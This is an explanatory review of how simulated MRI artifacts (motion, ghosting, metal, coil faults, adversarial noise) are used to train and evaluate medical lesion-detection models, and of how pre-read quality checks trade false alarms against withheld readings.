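TorchIO's standard function rotated the head five or ten times at random moments, by random angles of up to 15 degrees around each of three axes. The modified version simulated nods, tilting the head up by 15 degrees and back at evenly spaced times during the 316-second scan. It split each nod into four steps, so ten nods required 40 transformed images. It also used the scanner's real phase-encoding direction, which users cannot set in the standard function.

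One of the measures was the coefficient of joint variation, which rises as image quality falls:

$$\text{CJV}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{white}}+\sigma_{\text{gray}}}{|\mu_{\text{white}}-\mu_{\text{gray}}|}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of brightness in the brain's white or gray matter. The researchers also measured the contrast-to-noise ratio between these tissues and the signal-to-noise ratio within tissues. They then ran six programs that outline the cortex and calculated how well each outline matched the same program's outline on the still scan.

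| Measure | Standard minus real | Modified minus real | r², standard | r², modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of joint variation | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.23 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | −0.29 | −0.09 | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.055 | 0.23 |
| Dice score for the cortex | −0.15 | 0.03 | not given | not given |

The first two columns of results show the average error of each simulation. The modified version came closer to real motion on every measure except the signal-to-noise ratio, which it made too low. The standard version's error in the Dice score grew with more motion, from 0.13 for five nods to 0.19 for ten. The Dice figures for five and ten nods exclude one program, BrainSuite, which failed on most of the scans with real motion.

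The value r² is the share of the variation between real scans that the simulated scans predict. It was at most 0.24 even for the modified version, so the simulation could not predict how badly nodding would damage a particular scan. This is partly because nobody recorded how far or how fast each volunteer nodded. The simulation used the same nod for everyone, but some volunteers' scans were worse with five nods than with ten. The low values therefore do not prove that the physics was wrong. The good average match may also overstate the simulation's accuracy, because the researchers chose the 15-degree angle by trial and error.

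The comparison covered T1-weighted images and the outline of the cortex, so it does not show whether simulated motion hides or imitates microbleeds as often as real motion does.

A simulation can be useful for training even if it matches real scans less closely. Olsson and colleagues point out that TorchIO's randomness is deliberate because it gives the model more variety to learn from. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* describes a method that goes further. It generates artificial brain images from anatomical maps, then varies their contrast, brightness, blur and noise widely, so that a real scan is only one more variation. Shaw and colleagues consider it an open question how much realism training needs.

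### Rare artifacts and faulty coil elements

Simulation is most valuable for artifacts that are too rare to collect. *An Efficient Semi-Supervised Quality Control System Trained Using Physics-Based MRI-Artefact Generators* (Ravi, Barkhof and colleagues, 2022) simulates nine problems in brain scans, including zippers, wrapped-around anatomy and images with the wrong label. Some of the settings are extreme. The ghosting generator, for example, can replace up to half of the k-space lines with lines from a copy of the head rotated by up to 90 degrees.

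Their system also chooses the minimum severity automatically. The researchers first trained a network, $D$, to estimate the chance that an image is real and free of artifacts. For each artifact generator $S_\theta$, they then looked for the settings $\theta$ that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(S_\theta(X))\big]+\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the network easily detects the artifact, and the second is small when the artifact's settings are mild. The best compromise is roughly the weakest artifact that the network can still detect. The program then draws severities evenly from that level upward.

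This suits a system that checks scan quality, because such a system must learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable scans. Training a lesion model also requires an upper limit on artifact severity, beyond which the lesion is no longer visible, and the method does not provide one.

Metal implants need a more elaborate simulation. *OpenMASC* (2026) notes that large public collections such as fastMRI contain no scans with metal artifacts, and that simple image-based models do not reproduce how a particular implant distorts k-space. Its program divides CT scans into tissue types to build a virtual body, then simulates an MRI scan with and without metal. The earlier *MASC* (2026) used the same approach with a hip implant and CT scans of 200 people, and radiologists checked the results. Both projects train networks to plan scans and remove metal artifacts. To train a lesion detector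 this way, developers would also need virtual bodies with realistic tumors.

*Super-resolution sodium MRI of human gliomas at 3T* avoids that difficulty by starting from patients who already had tumors. The study added noise, distortion from uneven magnetic fields and other artifacts to 4,573 clean scans of 1,390 people, then used them to train a network to improve images. Lesion detectors could learn from similar data, but the rule of leaving the label unchanged would need an exception for distortion. Because distortion moves tissue, the program would have to move the tumor's outline with it.

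TorchIO has no transform for simulating faulty coil elements, and its bias field is a poor substitute because it dims the noise as well as the signal. Two recent projects come closer, although both aim to improve how scanners reconstruct images. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) generates a new arrangement of coil elements for every training example and calculates the signal each element would receive. *CoilDrop-MRI* (2026) withholds the signals of randomly chosen elements and trains a network to predict them from the remaining signals.

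Developers could build a fault simulator from the same parts. *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* describes the general pattern of coil sensitivity as easy to simulate: high near the element, with a rapid fall-off. A program could use such patterns to split a finished image into separate coil signals, add noise to each, and combine all of them except that of the broken element $f$:

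$$I'(r)=\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq f}\big|C_j(r)\,M(r)+n_j(r)\big|^2}$$

Here $M(r)$ is the brightness of the original image, $C_j(r)$ is the sensitivity of element $j$, and $n_j(r)$ is its noise. Near the broken element, the signal would fall but the noise from the other elements would remain, as in a real fault. The program would wrongly dim the noise already in the original image, so the method would work best on scans with very little noise.

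### Noise designed to mislead the model

With random simulation, many training examples contain artifacts that the model already handles well. Adversarial training instead searches for the changes that cause the most errors. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model to Reduce the Interference*, Hu, Guo and colleagues used a four-step version of it to train a prostate cancer detector to handle rectal gas.

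First, they collected scans with severe rectal artifacts that had misled several models. Second, they used VGGNet-16, an existing image-recognition network, to extract the style of these artifacts, such as their shapes and changes in brightness. The network's intermediate layers respond to texture and pattern, so images that produce similar values in those layers look alike in style.

Third, they generated noise in this style and optimized it to cause as many errors as possible. A further constraint, based on the network's deeper layers, kept the noise from changing important content such as the structure of a lesion. In outline, the noise $\delta$ solves

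$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)-\alpha\,D_{\text{style}}(\delta,g)-\beta\,D_{\text{content}}(x+\delta,x)$$

where $g$ is a scan with a real gas artifact, the two $D$ terms measure differences in style and content, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. The researchers made separate noise for the T2-weighted image, the DWI scan and the ADC map. They added it voxel by voxel and clipped the result to the original brightness range.

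Fourth, they trained the detector on both the original and altered scans, using the original labels for both. They alternated between updating the detector and updating the noise, so that as the detector learned to ignore some noise, the program could find new noise that still misled it.

The content constraint guards against erasing lesions more directly than a fixed severity limit does, but it protects only what VGGNet-16 represents as content, which might not include a small, faint tumor. The noise also imitates gas only partly, because real gas displaces tissue on DWI and the noise does not. A detector trained this way may learn to ignore the bright and dark patterns around the rectum but still fail when a tumor appears in the wrong place.

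## How artifact augmentation is tested and how much it helps

Artifact augmentation is useful only if it reduces a model's errors on patients' scans. Many studies cannot show whether it does, because they tested it on simulated artifacts, compared the model with a weak alternative, or had the model outline healthy anatomy instead of lesions.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses scans with real artifacts and reliable reference answers, but those answers are hard to get from a badly corrupted scan. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to outline the heart in scans of 40 healthy volunteers. Each volunteer was scanned while holding their breath as instructed, holding it for half as long, breathing freely and breathing heavily. The organizers left out the scans with severe motion because they had no reliable reference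 outlines for them, so the contest did not test the models on the worst scans.

A clean scan of the same person solves this problem because experts can mark the anatomy or the lesion on it. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (2026) obtained pairs of motion-affected and clean scans at three Chinese hospitals by rescanning patients within 30 minutes of noticing motion.

The comparison model should be trained the same way, but without the simulated artifacts. Default augmentation already adds noise, lowers the resolution and changes the contrast. If the comparison model is trained with no augmentation at all, the measured benefit of the simulated artifacts will include gains that default augmentation would have produced on its own.

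The test should also include clean scans, because most patients keep fairly still. In the Danish stroke study, both readers saw motion in only 7.4 percent of scans. If augmentation raised specificity by 10 points in those scans but lowered it by 1 point in the rest, the hospital would get slightly more false alarms overall.

The test should also report sensitivity and specificity for each grade of artifact severity, at a threshold chosen beforehand. After augmentation, a model may raise fewer false alarms on corrupted scans only because it flags fewer findings overall, in which case it would also miss more lesions. A Dice score or an AUC would not show whether this had happened or the model had become better at telling artifacts from lesions.

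Reviewers have begun to record some of these details. The checklist in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* covers whether each study tested on real or simulated motion, how many levels of motion it included, which other models it compared and whether it used outside data.

### Why testing on the training simulator is circular

Many studies add artifacts to the test scans with the same program that they used in training. The error that matters to a hospital has two parts:

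$$R_{\text{real}}=R_{\text{sim}}+(R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{sim}})$$

$R_{\text{sim}}$ is the model's average loss on scans with simulated artifacts, and $R_{\text{real}}$ is its average loss on scans with real ones. Training lowers $R_{\text{sim}}$ directly. A test on new patients with the same simulator shows that the model did not merely memorize its training patients, but it measures only $R_{\text{sim}}$. The gap between the two losses remains unknown, and it can grow if the model learns peculiarities of the simulator.

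In *AI in motion*, two radiologists rated the similarity of simulated artifacts to real ones from 1 (none) to 5 (maximum). The average score was 3.6 to 3.8 within a slice but only 2.6 to 3.1 across slices, because the program put the same artifact in every slice, while real artifacts varied in position and strength. A lesion detector trained on these images might learn to dismiss a bright band only if it runs through every slice. It would then do well on simulated test scans but still report a real band in a single slice as a lesion.

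Testing with a different simulator from the one used in training helps, but the two may still resemble each other. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied this with models that classify small photographs. Overlapping copies of a shifted or rotated photograph look like blur, and training on them made the models much better at handling motion blur, although no training image contained it. Training with color changes did not help.

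They then trained models with 512 combinations of nine simple image changes and measured how closely each combination resembled 15 types of test corruption. Their distance is

$$d=\min_{a}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

where $f$ is the average effect of an image change on the last hidden layer of a network, $a$ runs over the changes sampled for training, and $c$ over versions of the test corruption. The distance is small if even one training change has nearly the same effect as the corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Several popular augmentation methods then did much worse on a new set of corruptions that the researchers had chosen to be unlike the usual ones.

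If MRI models behave similarly, default augmentation may protect them against some artifacts that it does not simulate. But a model that handles simulated ghosting might still fail on zipper or metal artifacts.

Researchers who reconstruct images from k-space call a related mistake an "inverse crime." *Subtle Data Crimes* (2021) describes it as testing an algorithm on simulated data that happen to suit the algorithm. For example, if the same simplified model both creates the k-space data and reconstructs the image, the result shows less ringing than a real scan would. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) concludes that researchers must use real raw data to test models trained on synthetic data.

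In *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) measured how much simulated motion can exaggerate how well a correction method works. They took eight scans of volunteers who had moved their heads on request, and simulated motion of similar severity in eight clean scans. They then corrected all 16 with a program called MotionTTT. One person compared every real scan with every simulated one without knowing which was which. The real scan had clearly more artifacts left in 75 percent of the 64 pairs, and the two were about equal in the rest.

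The 64 comparisons involve only 16 scans and one judge, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The simulated scans also came from the same public collection as the program's training scans, which may have made them easier to correct. Another likely reason for the gap is that the simulation moved the head only between bursts of measurement, which matches MotionTTT's method of estimating one head position per burst. Real heads can also move during a burst, and their movement disturbs the magnetic field. Wang, Klug and colleagues still consider simulation useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how well they will work in practice.

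### Bones of volunteers who moved on purpose

*AI in motion* meets three of the four requirements because it used real motion, included default augmentation and reported results on clean scans. The researchers, in Aachen, trained a network to outline the thigh bone and the two bones of the lower leg. A second program used the outlines to measure torsion, the angle by which a bone is twisted along its length.

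The study used scans of 93 patients with an average age of 13, 74 for training and 19 for choosing the final version of each network. All three networks used nnU-Net, a popular U-Net that configures itself for each task. The first was trained without augmentation. The second was trained with nnU-Net's default augmentations, such as rotation, scaling, noise, lower resolution and altered contrast. The third added simulated movement, ghosting, blur, uneven brightness and k-space spikes to these defaults.

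The program had a 50 percent chance of adding each simulated artifact to a training scan, except for spikes, which had a 2 percent chance. If it made these choices independently, only about 6 percent of the training scans had no simulated artifacts.

For the test, 20 healthy volunteers with an average age of 23 each had five scans. They lay still for one. During two others they flexed their feet up and down, with every breath in one scan and every third breath in the other. During the last two they tensed their buttock muscles at the same two rates. This gave 600 image stacks, covering the hip, knee and ankle on both sides. Two radiologists graded the artifacts in each stack, and a trained student drew the reference outlines on the scans taken at rest.

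The table shows the average Dice scores for the upper end of the thigh bone, where simulated artifacts made the largest difference.

| Training | No artifact | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Default augmentation | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Default plus simulated artifacts | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

On images with severe artifacts, default augmentation raised the score by 0.14, and the simulated artifacts raised it by another 0.07. The second increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). If the two strategies were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18 percent of the time.

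Across all bones and grades, default augmentation improved the Dice score by an average of 0.281 over no augmentation, and adding simulated artifacts raised the improvement to 0.287. The simulated artifacts therefore added only 0.006, which researchers could not have separated from the total gain without testing default augmentation alone. The network trained without augmentation was a weak baseline even on clean scans, where it scored only 0.33 for the upper end of the shin bone. It was trained on scans of children and tested on adults, whose bones are larger, which may be why random scaling and similar changes helped so much.

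The benefit seems larger for torsion angles. For the thigh bone with severe artifacts, the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between the software and the radiologists, was −0.10 without augmentation, 0.38 with default augmentation and 0.86 with simulated artifacts. The coefficient is close to 1 when measurement errors are small compared with the real differences between people, but a few very large errors can lower it sharply. The average error fell much less, from 7.0 degrees with default augmentation to 5.7 degrees with simulated artifacts. Without augmentation it was 20.6 degrees.

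Augmentation also affected whether the software could measure an angle at all. In 32 attempts to measure the shin bone on images with severe artifacts, the software produced a result once when trained without augmentation, 28 times with default augmentation and 30 times with simulated artifacts.

### Whether the extra benefit is minimal

The researchers concluded that simulated artifacts offer "minimal additional benefit" and recommended default augmentation for most purposes. Their results support this for scans with no, mild or moderate artifacts, where the two strategies' average Dice scores differed by at most 0.01 for any bone.

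The results for severe artifacts are less clear. A difference of 0.07 with a p-value of 0.18 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain larger than the 0.14 from default augmentation. The confidence intervals for agreement on the thigh-bone angle are also wide, from −0.17 to 0.76 with default augmentation and from 0.62 to 0.95 with simulated artifacts. These intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference.

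Only 27 of the 100 thigh-bone measurements involved severe artifacts. The researchers had calculated beforehand that about 17 volunteers would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but they had not designed the study to detect a small difference between two strategies in the worst scans alone.

The gain could also easily be due to chance, since it was the one larger difference among five comparisons. At the other four bone ends, the difference between the two strategies with severe artifacts was between −0.01 and 0.03. The researchers add that a radiographer might repeat or abandon a scan this bad, which would limit the practical value of any gain.

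Every test scan contained the bones the network was looking for, so the study could not measure specificity, and even a clear benefit for bones would not show that the augmentation prevents false lesions. Bones are also large, and their shape and position are similar in everyone, which helps a network complete an outline that motion has blurred. A microbleed can appear almost anywhere and has no distinctive shape. Simulated artifacts might therefore help a lesion detector more than they helped this network, or they might teach it to ignore real lesions.

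### A prostate model trained against rectal artifacts

The best evidence from patients with lesions comes from the prostate cancer detector that Hu, Guo and colleagues trained with noise imitating rectal artifacts. They compared it with a control model trained without this noise, testing both on the 2,203 men from three outside hospitals and using biopsies as the reference. The overall AUC for clinically significant cancer was 0.87 for the detector trained with noise and 0.81 for the control.

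| Rectal artifact | Men | AUC, control | AUC, new training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None visible | 1,551 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Mild | 232 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | 222 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Severe | 198 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The gain was statistically significant in every group except the men with mild artifacts. With severe artifacts, the confidence interval was 0.49 to 0.66 for the control and 0.67 to 0.82 for the new model, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the new model was still much less accurate in these men than in men without artifacts.

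The new training also helped in men without visible artifacts. Hu, Guo and colleagues attribute this to artifact noise too subtle for people to see. The added noise may also have helped the model with unfamiliar scanners and patients by making the training scans more varied. On held-out scans from the Dutch centers that supplied the training data, the AUC was 0.88 with the new training and 0.87 without it, a difference that chance could explain. If the added variety raised the AUC by about 0.05 at every artifact grade, then about 0.13 of the gain with severe artifacts came from better resistance to the artifacts.

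The main text does not state what augmentation the control model had. Both models build on nnU-Net, and the article links to the public code for the baseline model, so the control probably had nnU-Net's default augmentation. Even then, the study would not show that imitating rectal gas was necessary, because it had no third model trained on ordinary simulated artifacts or general adversarial noise. Hu, Guo and colleagues say that an earlier study with general adversarial noise had limited success against rectal artifacts, but that study used a two-dimensional model and a simpler task.

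They also ran a circular test, in which they added their own artificial noise to the scans of the 1,551 men without visible artifacts. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 with the new training and from 0.85 to 0.66 without it. The new model's lead grew only from 0.05 to 0.07, even though it had trained on this kind of noise. With severe real artifacts, its lead was 0.18. A simulated test can therefore underestimate the benefit of augmentation as well as overestimate it.

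The study does not report sensitivity or specificity by artifact severity, but it does report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes false marks into account. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, and the curve shows how it changes as the model finds more of the cancers. In men with severe artifacts, the area counted per lesion rose from 0.59 to 0.69. So the new model made fewer false marks on average for the same number of cancers found, but the area does not show how many it would make at the threshold a hospital would use.

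Two cases show that the training can lower the score of a false positive and raise the score of a missed cancer. In a 65-year-old man with severe artifacts and no cancer, the control model scored a spot 0.53, above its threshold of 0.45, while the new model scored it 0.38. In another man of the same age with equally severe artifacts, the control model missed a cancer, scoring it 0.28, while the new model scored it 0.54.

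### Brain tumors and the order of training scans

An earlier study, *Assessing Lesion Segmentation Bias of Neural Networks on Motion Corrupted Brain MRI* (Mathai, Wang and Cross, 2020), tested simulated motion on contrast-enhanced T1-weighted scans of 259 patients with high-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumor. The researchers divided the patients into four groups. They left one group's scans unchanged and simulated mild, moderate or severe motion in the others, with shifts of up to 2, 3 or 4 voxels and rotations of up to 1, 2 or 3 degrees.

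The researchers trained five networks to outline the tumor core. All versions had general augmentation, including flips, noise and blur. The researchers also compared two ways of introducing scans with motion during training. The usual method presents scans in random order. Curriculum learning starts with the easiest examples, here the scans without motion, and works up to the most severely corrupted ones.

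| Training scans | Test scans | Dice score, range over five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.64 to 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Clean | With motion | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.47 |
| With motion, random order | With motion | 0.54 to 0.62 | 0.58 |
| With motion, easiest first | With motion | 0.63 to 0.68 | 0.66 |

The test scans "with motion" include the group the researchers left unchanged. Training on simulated motion recovered about half of the lost accuracy when the scans came in random order and nearly all of it when they came in order of difficulty (curriculum learning). The reported 9 to 15 percent advantage of curriculum learning is a relative gain, equivalent to an increase of 0.06 to 0.10 in Dice score.

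Curriculum learning also gave significantly better results on the unchanged scans for all five networks, so part of its advantage had nothing to do with motion. Training lasted at most 30 passes through the data and stopped early if progress stalled, so the networks that saw the scans in random order may have trained poorly. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

The test was also circular, because the same program added motion to the training and test scans. Each network received only one image type, and only one to three slices at a time, so it had little other information to use when motion corrupted the image. All the patients had tumors, so the study could not measure how often the networks would falsely detect a tumor in a healthy brain.

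The augmentation may have caused one kind of false positive. The networks trained by curriculum learning tended to draw tumors slightly too large. Mathai and colleagues suggest that the simulated motion shifted the tumors a little relative to their labels, and that the networks compensated by marking a wider area. They propose shrinking the outlines afterwards. Shaw and colleagues' method of centering the average head position on the label might reduce the shift itself.

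### Results from other tasks

In a heart study, simulated artifacts alone helped slightly more than ordinary augmentation alone, but combining the two added little. *Deep Learning using K-space Based Data Augmentation* (2018) trained a network to recognize heart scans with motion artifacts. The network found 47 percent of them without augmentation, 60 percent when the researchers shifted the training images, 64 percent when they added simulated k-space errors instead, and 65 percent when they did both. The simulated artifacts gave this network extra examples of what it had to find, whereas a network that detects lesions must learn to ignore artifacts.

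Ravi and colleagues tested their quality control system on simulated artifacts and on real ones that experts had identified in a multiple sclerosis trial. They report that augmentation improved performance by up to 12.5 percentage points, but this again measures how well the system recognizes artifacts, not lesions.

In the heart-outlining contest, teams that simulated motion had no obvious advantage. Of the two teams that tied for first, one used rotations, flips, zooms, sharpening and smoothing, and the other used adversarial changes to the images. A team that altered k-space tied for second, and another that simulated motion finished lower. The teams also used different networks and training data, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of augmentation.

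Studies often change several things at once, which makes the effect of each hard to judge. *Deep-learning segmentation of the substantia nigra from multiparametric MRI* describes a network that outlines a small structure deep in the brain, for use in Parkinson's disease. The researchers added simulated motion and bias fields to the training scans, along with noise, contrast changes, elastic stretching and larger rotations. The Dice score stayed at about 0.74 on Norwegian scans like those used in training and improved overall on scans from elsewhere, reaching 0.68 and 0.66 in two outside groups. The researchers chose bias fields because the outside scans were visibly uneven in brightness, so these may have been the most useful addition, but their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

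Developers of lesion models already train with simulated artifacts, but they differ on how many to add. *Comparative evaluation of training strategies using partially labelled datasets* (2026) trained models to outline strokes and white matter lesions on FLAIR. It added motion, ghosting, spikes and bias fields with a probability of 5 percent each, so about 19 percent of the training images would have at least one artifact. In *AI in motion*, the figure was about 94 percent. *WHITE-Net*, another white matter model, was also trained with motion, ghosting and spikes.

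The lower proportion of artifact images in training might be enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of two corruptions, the error on one corruption stayed low until that corruption was almost absent from the mixture. But a photograph with noise still shows the same object, whereas an artifact can look exactly like a lesion. In that case, the training mix directly affects the score.

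### Evidence on false lesions

No published study appears to compare lesion specificity with and without artifact augmentation at each grade of severity. A newer prostate paper, *A multi-architecture study of specificity refinement and false-positive mechanism analysis* (2026), reports specificity for a different remedy, a small network added to the end of a cancer detector to filter its marks. In one test, specificity per case rose from 0.469 to 0.549 without a loss of sensitivity, so false alarms fell from 53 to 45 percent of cases without significant cancer.

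The gain was not reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different splits of the data into training and test scans, specificity improved in only 9 of 15 comparisons, and the relative change ranged from −22 to +28 percent. A test of artifact augmentation would need the same repetition, since a single training run could make the augmentation look helpful or harmful.

The study also found that false positives had about the same contrast as real cancers in the original images, both for five network designs and for patients from an outside group. The researchers did not establish what these false positives were, so some may have been artifacts and others benign tissue. If contrast were the only clue, augmentation could not teach a model to separate them from cancer.

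The design that Krag and colleagues used for stroke scans could provide the missing evidence. Researchers would run two versions of the same tool, one trained with simulated artifacts and one without, on the same consecutive patients. Suppose that, among patients who moved during the scan and had no bleed, the augmented version removed a false alarm for bleeding in 20 percent but introduced a new one in 7 percent. Specificity in this group would rise from about 67 to 80 percent. The study would need roughly 125 such patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. The Danish hospital had 54 such patients among 775, so about 1,800 consecutive patients would be enough.

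Measuring sensitivity this way would take far longer, because only three of the 775 patients had both a bleed and agreed motion. It would be more practical to start with patients known to have a bleed and collect pairs of scans, one with motion and one repeated soon afterwards without it.

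## Checking and correcting scans before the model reads them

A hospital that buys a finished lesion model usually cannot retrain it on simulated artifacts, but it can screen or correct scans before the model reads them. It can run a second program that checks each scan for artifacts or tries to remove them.

A quality-check program first scores the scan for artifacts, ideally while the patient is still in the scanner. If the score is below a threshold, the lesion model analyzes the scan as usual. Otherwise, the system either prompts the radiographer to repeat the scan or abstains, in which case a radiologist reads the scan without an AI result.

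### What a stricter check costs

This table uses invented numbers for a bleed detector that reads scans from 1,000 patients with suspected stroke. The false-alarm rates rise with motion roughly as they did in the Danish stroke study.

| Invented example | No motion | Some motion | Marked motion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 750 | 170 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a bleed | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
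| Bleeds the model finds | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms | 74 | 33 | 25 | 132 |

A lenient check that withholds only scans with marked motion prevents 25 false alarms, but 80 patients lose their AI reading, or about three for each false alarm prevented. A strict check that withholds every scan with motion prevents 58 false alarms, but 250 patients lose their reading, including half of those with a bleed. Compared with the lenient check, the strict check withholds about five more readings for each additional false alarm it prevents.

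The patients whose scans the model doesn't read are often the sickest. In the example, 4 percent of patients whose scans show motion have a bleed, compared with 1.3 percent of the others. In the Danish study, the patients who moved were older and more often had a weak arm or leg or a fresh infarct. *Motion Artifact Reduction Using U-Net Model with Three-Dimensional Simulation-Based Datasets* notes that children and people with diseases that cause involuntary movement also have trouble lying still.

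Abstaining can also make a model look better than it is. If a study counts only the scans that the model reads, the strict check raises sensitivity from 85 percent (17 of 20 bleeds) to 90 percent (9 of 10). Across all 20 bleeds, sensitivity falls to 45 percent, because the model now finds 9 instead of 17.

This does less harm if radiologists find the other bleeds unaided, but those in the Danish study missed a third of the bleeds in their original reports. If the hospital uses AI results to decide which scans to read first, it should not treat a missing result as normal, because these patients would then wait longest.

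Repeating the scan avoids some of these losses. Eighty repeats at three and a half minutes each would take less than five hours of scanner time per 1,000 patients. If half succeeded, the model could read scans from 40 more patients. But someone who could not lie still the first time may move again, and sedation carries risks for children and older people. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* cites an estimate that repeated scans may cost more than $300,000 per scanner each year.

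### Programs that detect motion

The example assumes a perfect quality check, but real ones make mistakes. *Deep Learning-Based Automatic Detection and Grading of Motion-Related Artifacts* (2023) describes a program that takes about four seconds to grade motion artifacts in liver MRI on a three-step scale. Researchers trained it on 336 examinations, then tested it on 313 later examinations from the same hospital and 329 from three other institutions. The table shows how well it recognized the worst grade.

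| Liver motion detector | Same hospital | Other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per slice | 91.5% (97/106) | 93.3% (265/284) |
| Specificity per slice | 96.8% (1,134/1,172) | 91.6% (948/1,035) |
| Sensitivity per examination | 92.0% (23/25) | 90.0% (72/80) |
| Specificity per examination | 99.7% (287/288) | 96.0% (239/249) |

In the invented example, if a check had the last column's accuracy per examination, it would catch 72 of the 80 scans with marked motion. It would also withhold about 37 of the other 920, so about a third of the scans it withheld would have been good enough to read.

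These figures measure how well the program matches human grades of motion. They do not show whether a lesion model would have failed on the flagged scans, or whether a liver tumor makes the program more likely to flag a scan by mistake.

*Interpretable Motion Artificat Detection in Structural Brain MRI* (Nithianandam, Kaur and Sao, 2026) uses a much simpler method to check brain scans, with only 209 adjustable numbers. It measures how sharply brightness changes from one voxel to the next. Motion softens real edges and adds faint false ones in smooth tissue, which changes the mix of weak and strong edges. One part of the program checks slices, another checks three-dimensional blocks, and a scan must pass both.

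Screening is stricter when a scan must pass two checks instead of one. Suppose each check wrongly accepts 10 percent of poor scans and wrongly rejects 10 percent of good ones. If their errors are independent, the two checks together accept only 1 percent of poor scans but reject 19 percent of good ones.

The program correctly judged 94 percent of scans from collections it had trained on and 89 percent from a collection it had not. One of the two collections contains only healthy adults, many of them in their twenties, so the results may not apply to older patients with lesions.

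### When a lesion looks like an artifact

A quality check can mistake a real lesion for an artifact and reject the scan. The model then doesn't read a scan that shows disease it should have found.

In *Slice-Wise Quality Assessment of High b Value Breast DWI*, Markale, Brock and colleagues (2026) observed this error in a network for detecting artifacts in breast DWI. They trained one version to detect abnormally bright artifacts, which can come from skin folds or poorly suppressed fat, and another to detect dark ones, which can come from pulsation or signal loss. Tumors and bright artifacts both stand out against dark tissue on these images.

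| Breast DWI artifact detector | Bright artifacts | Dark artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Share of affected slices found | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The test set for bright artifacts had 1,836 slices, each showing one breast, and 280 of them had an artifact. The network flagged roughly 400 slices, about half of them wrongly. In some of the wrongly flagged slices, it had mistaken a true lesion for an artifact, but Markale and colleagues do not say how many. They suggest adding other image types or a separate lesion detector to help distinguish artifacts from lesions. They did not test whether removing the flagged slices would improve lesion detection.

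In ordinary patients, an even smaller share of the flags might be correct. The preprint *Slice-Wise Quality Assessment of High b-Value Breast DWI* (2026) used 156 of 1,383 examinations, chosen mainly because they had severe artifacts. If only 5 percent of slices had a bright artifact and the network's error rates stayed the same, fewer than one flag in four would be correct.

Some quality checks flag lesions by design. Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, built one for radiotherapy, where software uses MRI scans to plan treatment. Like the anomaly detector IterMask3D, it learned only from normal scans. One network compresses each slice into a grid of codes, and a second learns to predict hidden codes from the visible ones. For a new scan, the program calculates how surprising each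 code is:

$$s=-\ln p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the second network gave to the actual code. A code with probability 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 scores 6.9. The program also replaces some codes with predicted ones, rebuilds the image and compares it with the original. The final score is the number of pixels that either method marks as abnormal.

The AUC was 0.97 for simulated artifacts in pelvic scans and 0.95 for real problems such as hip implants and cropped images. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of normal scans, the program flagged about 91 percent of abnormal ones in both tests. It missed all five cases with a hydrogel spacer, a gel cushion that doctors place next to the prostate before radiotherapy.

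For brain scans, the AUC was 0.81, but only 30 of the 255 abnormalities in that test were motion or possible artifacts. Most of the others were signs of disease or earlier surgery, and flagging them counted as a success. This makes sense in radiotherapy, where staff should look at anything unusual before treatment. But if the same program screened scans for a lesion detector, it would withhold many of them because they contain lesions. Its score counts pixels, so large tumors would be more likely to trigger it than small infarcts.

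Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether their score predicts errors in later steps, but they describe an earlier prostate study in which a cancer detector performed worse on scans with high uncertainty scores. A hospital needs this kind of evidence to choose a threshold, because the purpose of finding artifacts is to prevent wrong diagnoses.

### Programs that detect coil faults

Checking patients' scans could also reveal a failing MRI coil element between routine tests. Hospitals are required to test each element only once a year (McKeown, 2022, *Continuous MRI Coil Quality Control Using Clinical Imaging Data*). The usual daily signal-to-noise test can miss a faulty element (Tracey, Moss and Ashmore, 2023, *Application of synthetic data in the training of artificial intelligence*).

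Tracey and colleagues simulated coil failures in 3,958 abdominal and pelvic images from 497 patients and trained a network to recognize them. The network was right 92 percent of the time on 109 new images, some with real faults, and 92 percent of the time on another set of 249 images, where five radiographers averaged 60 percent. Training on simulated faults was therefore enough for the network to detect real ones, at least in these parts of the body.

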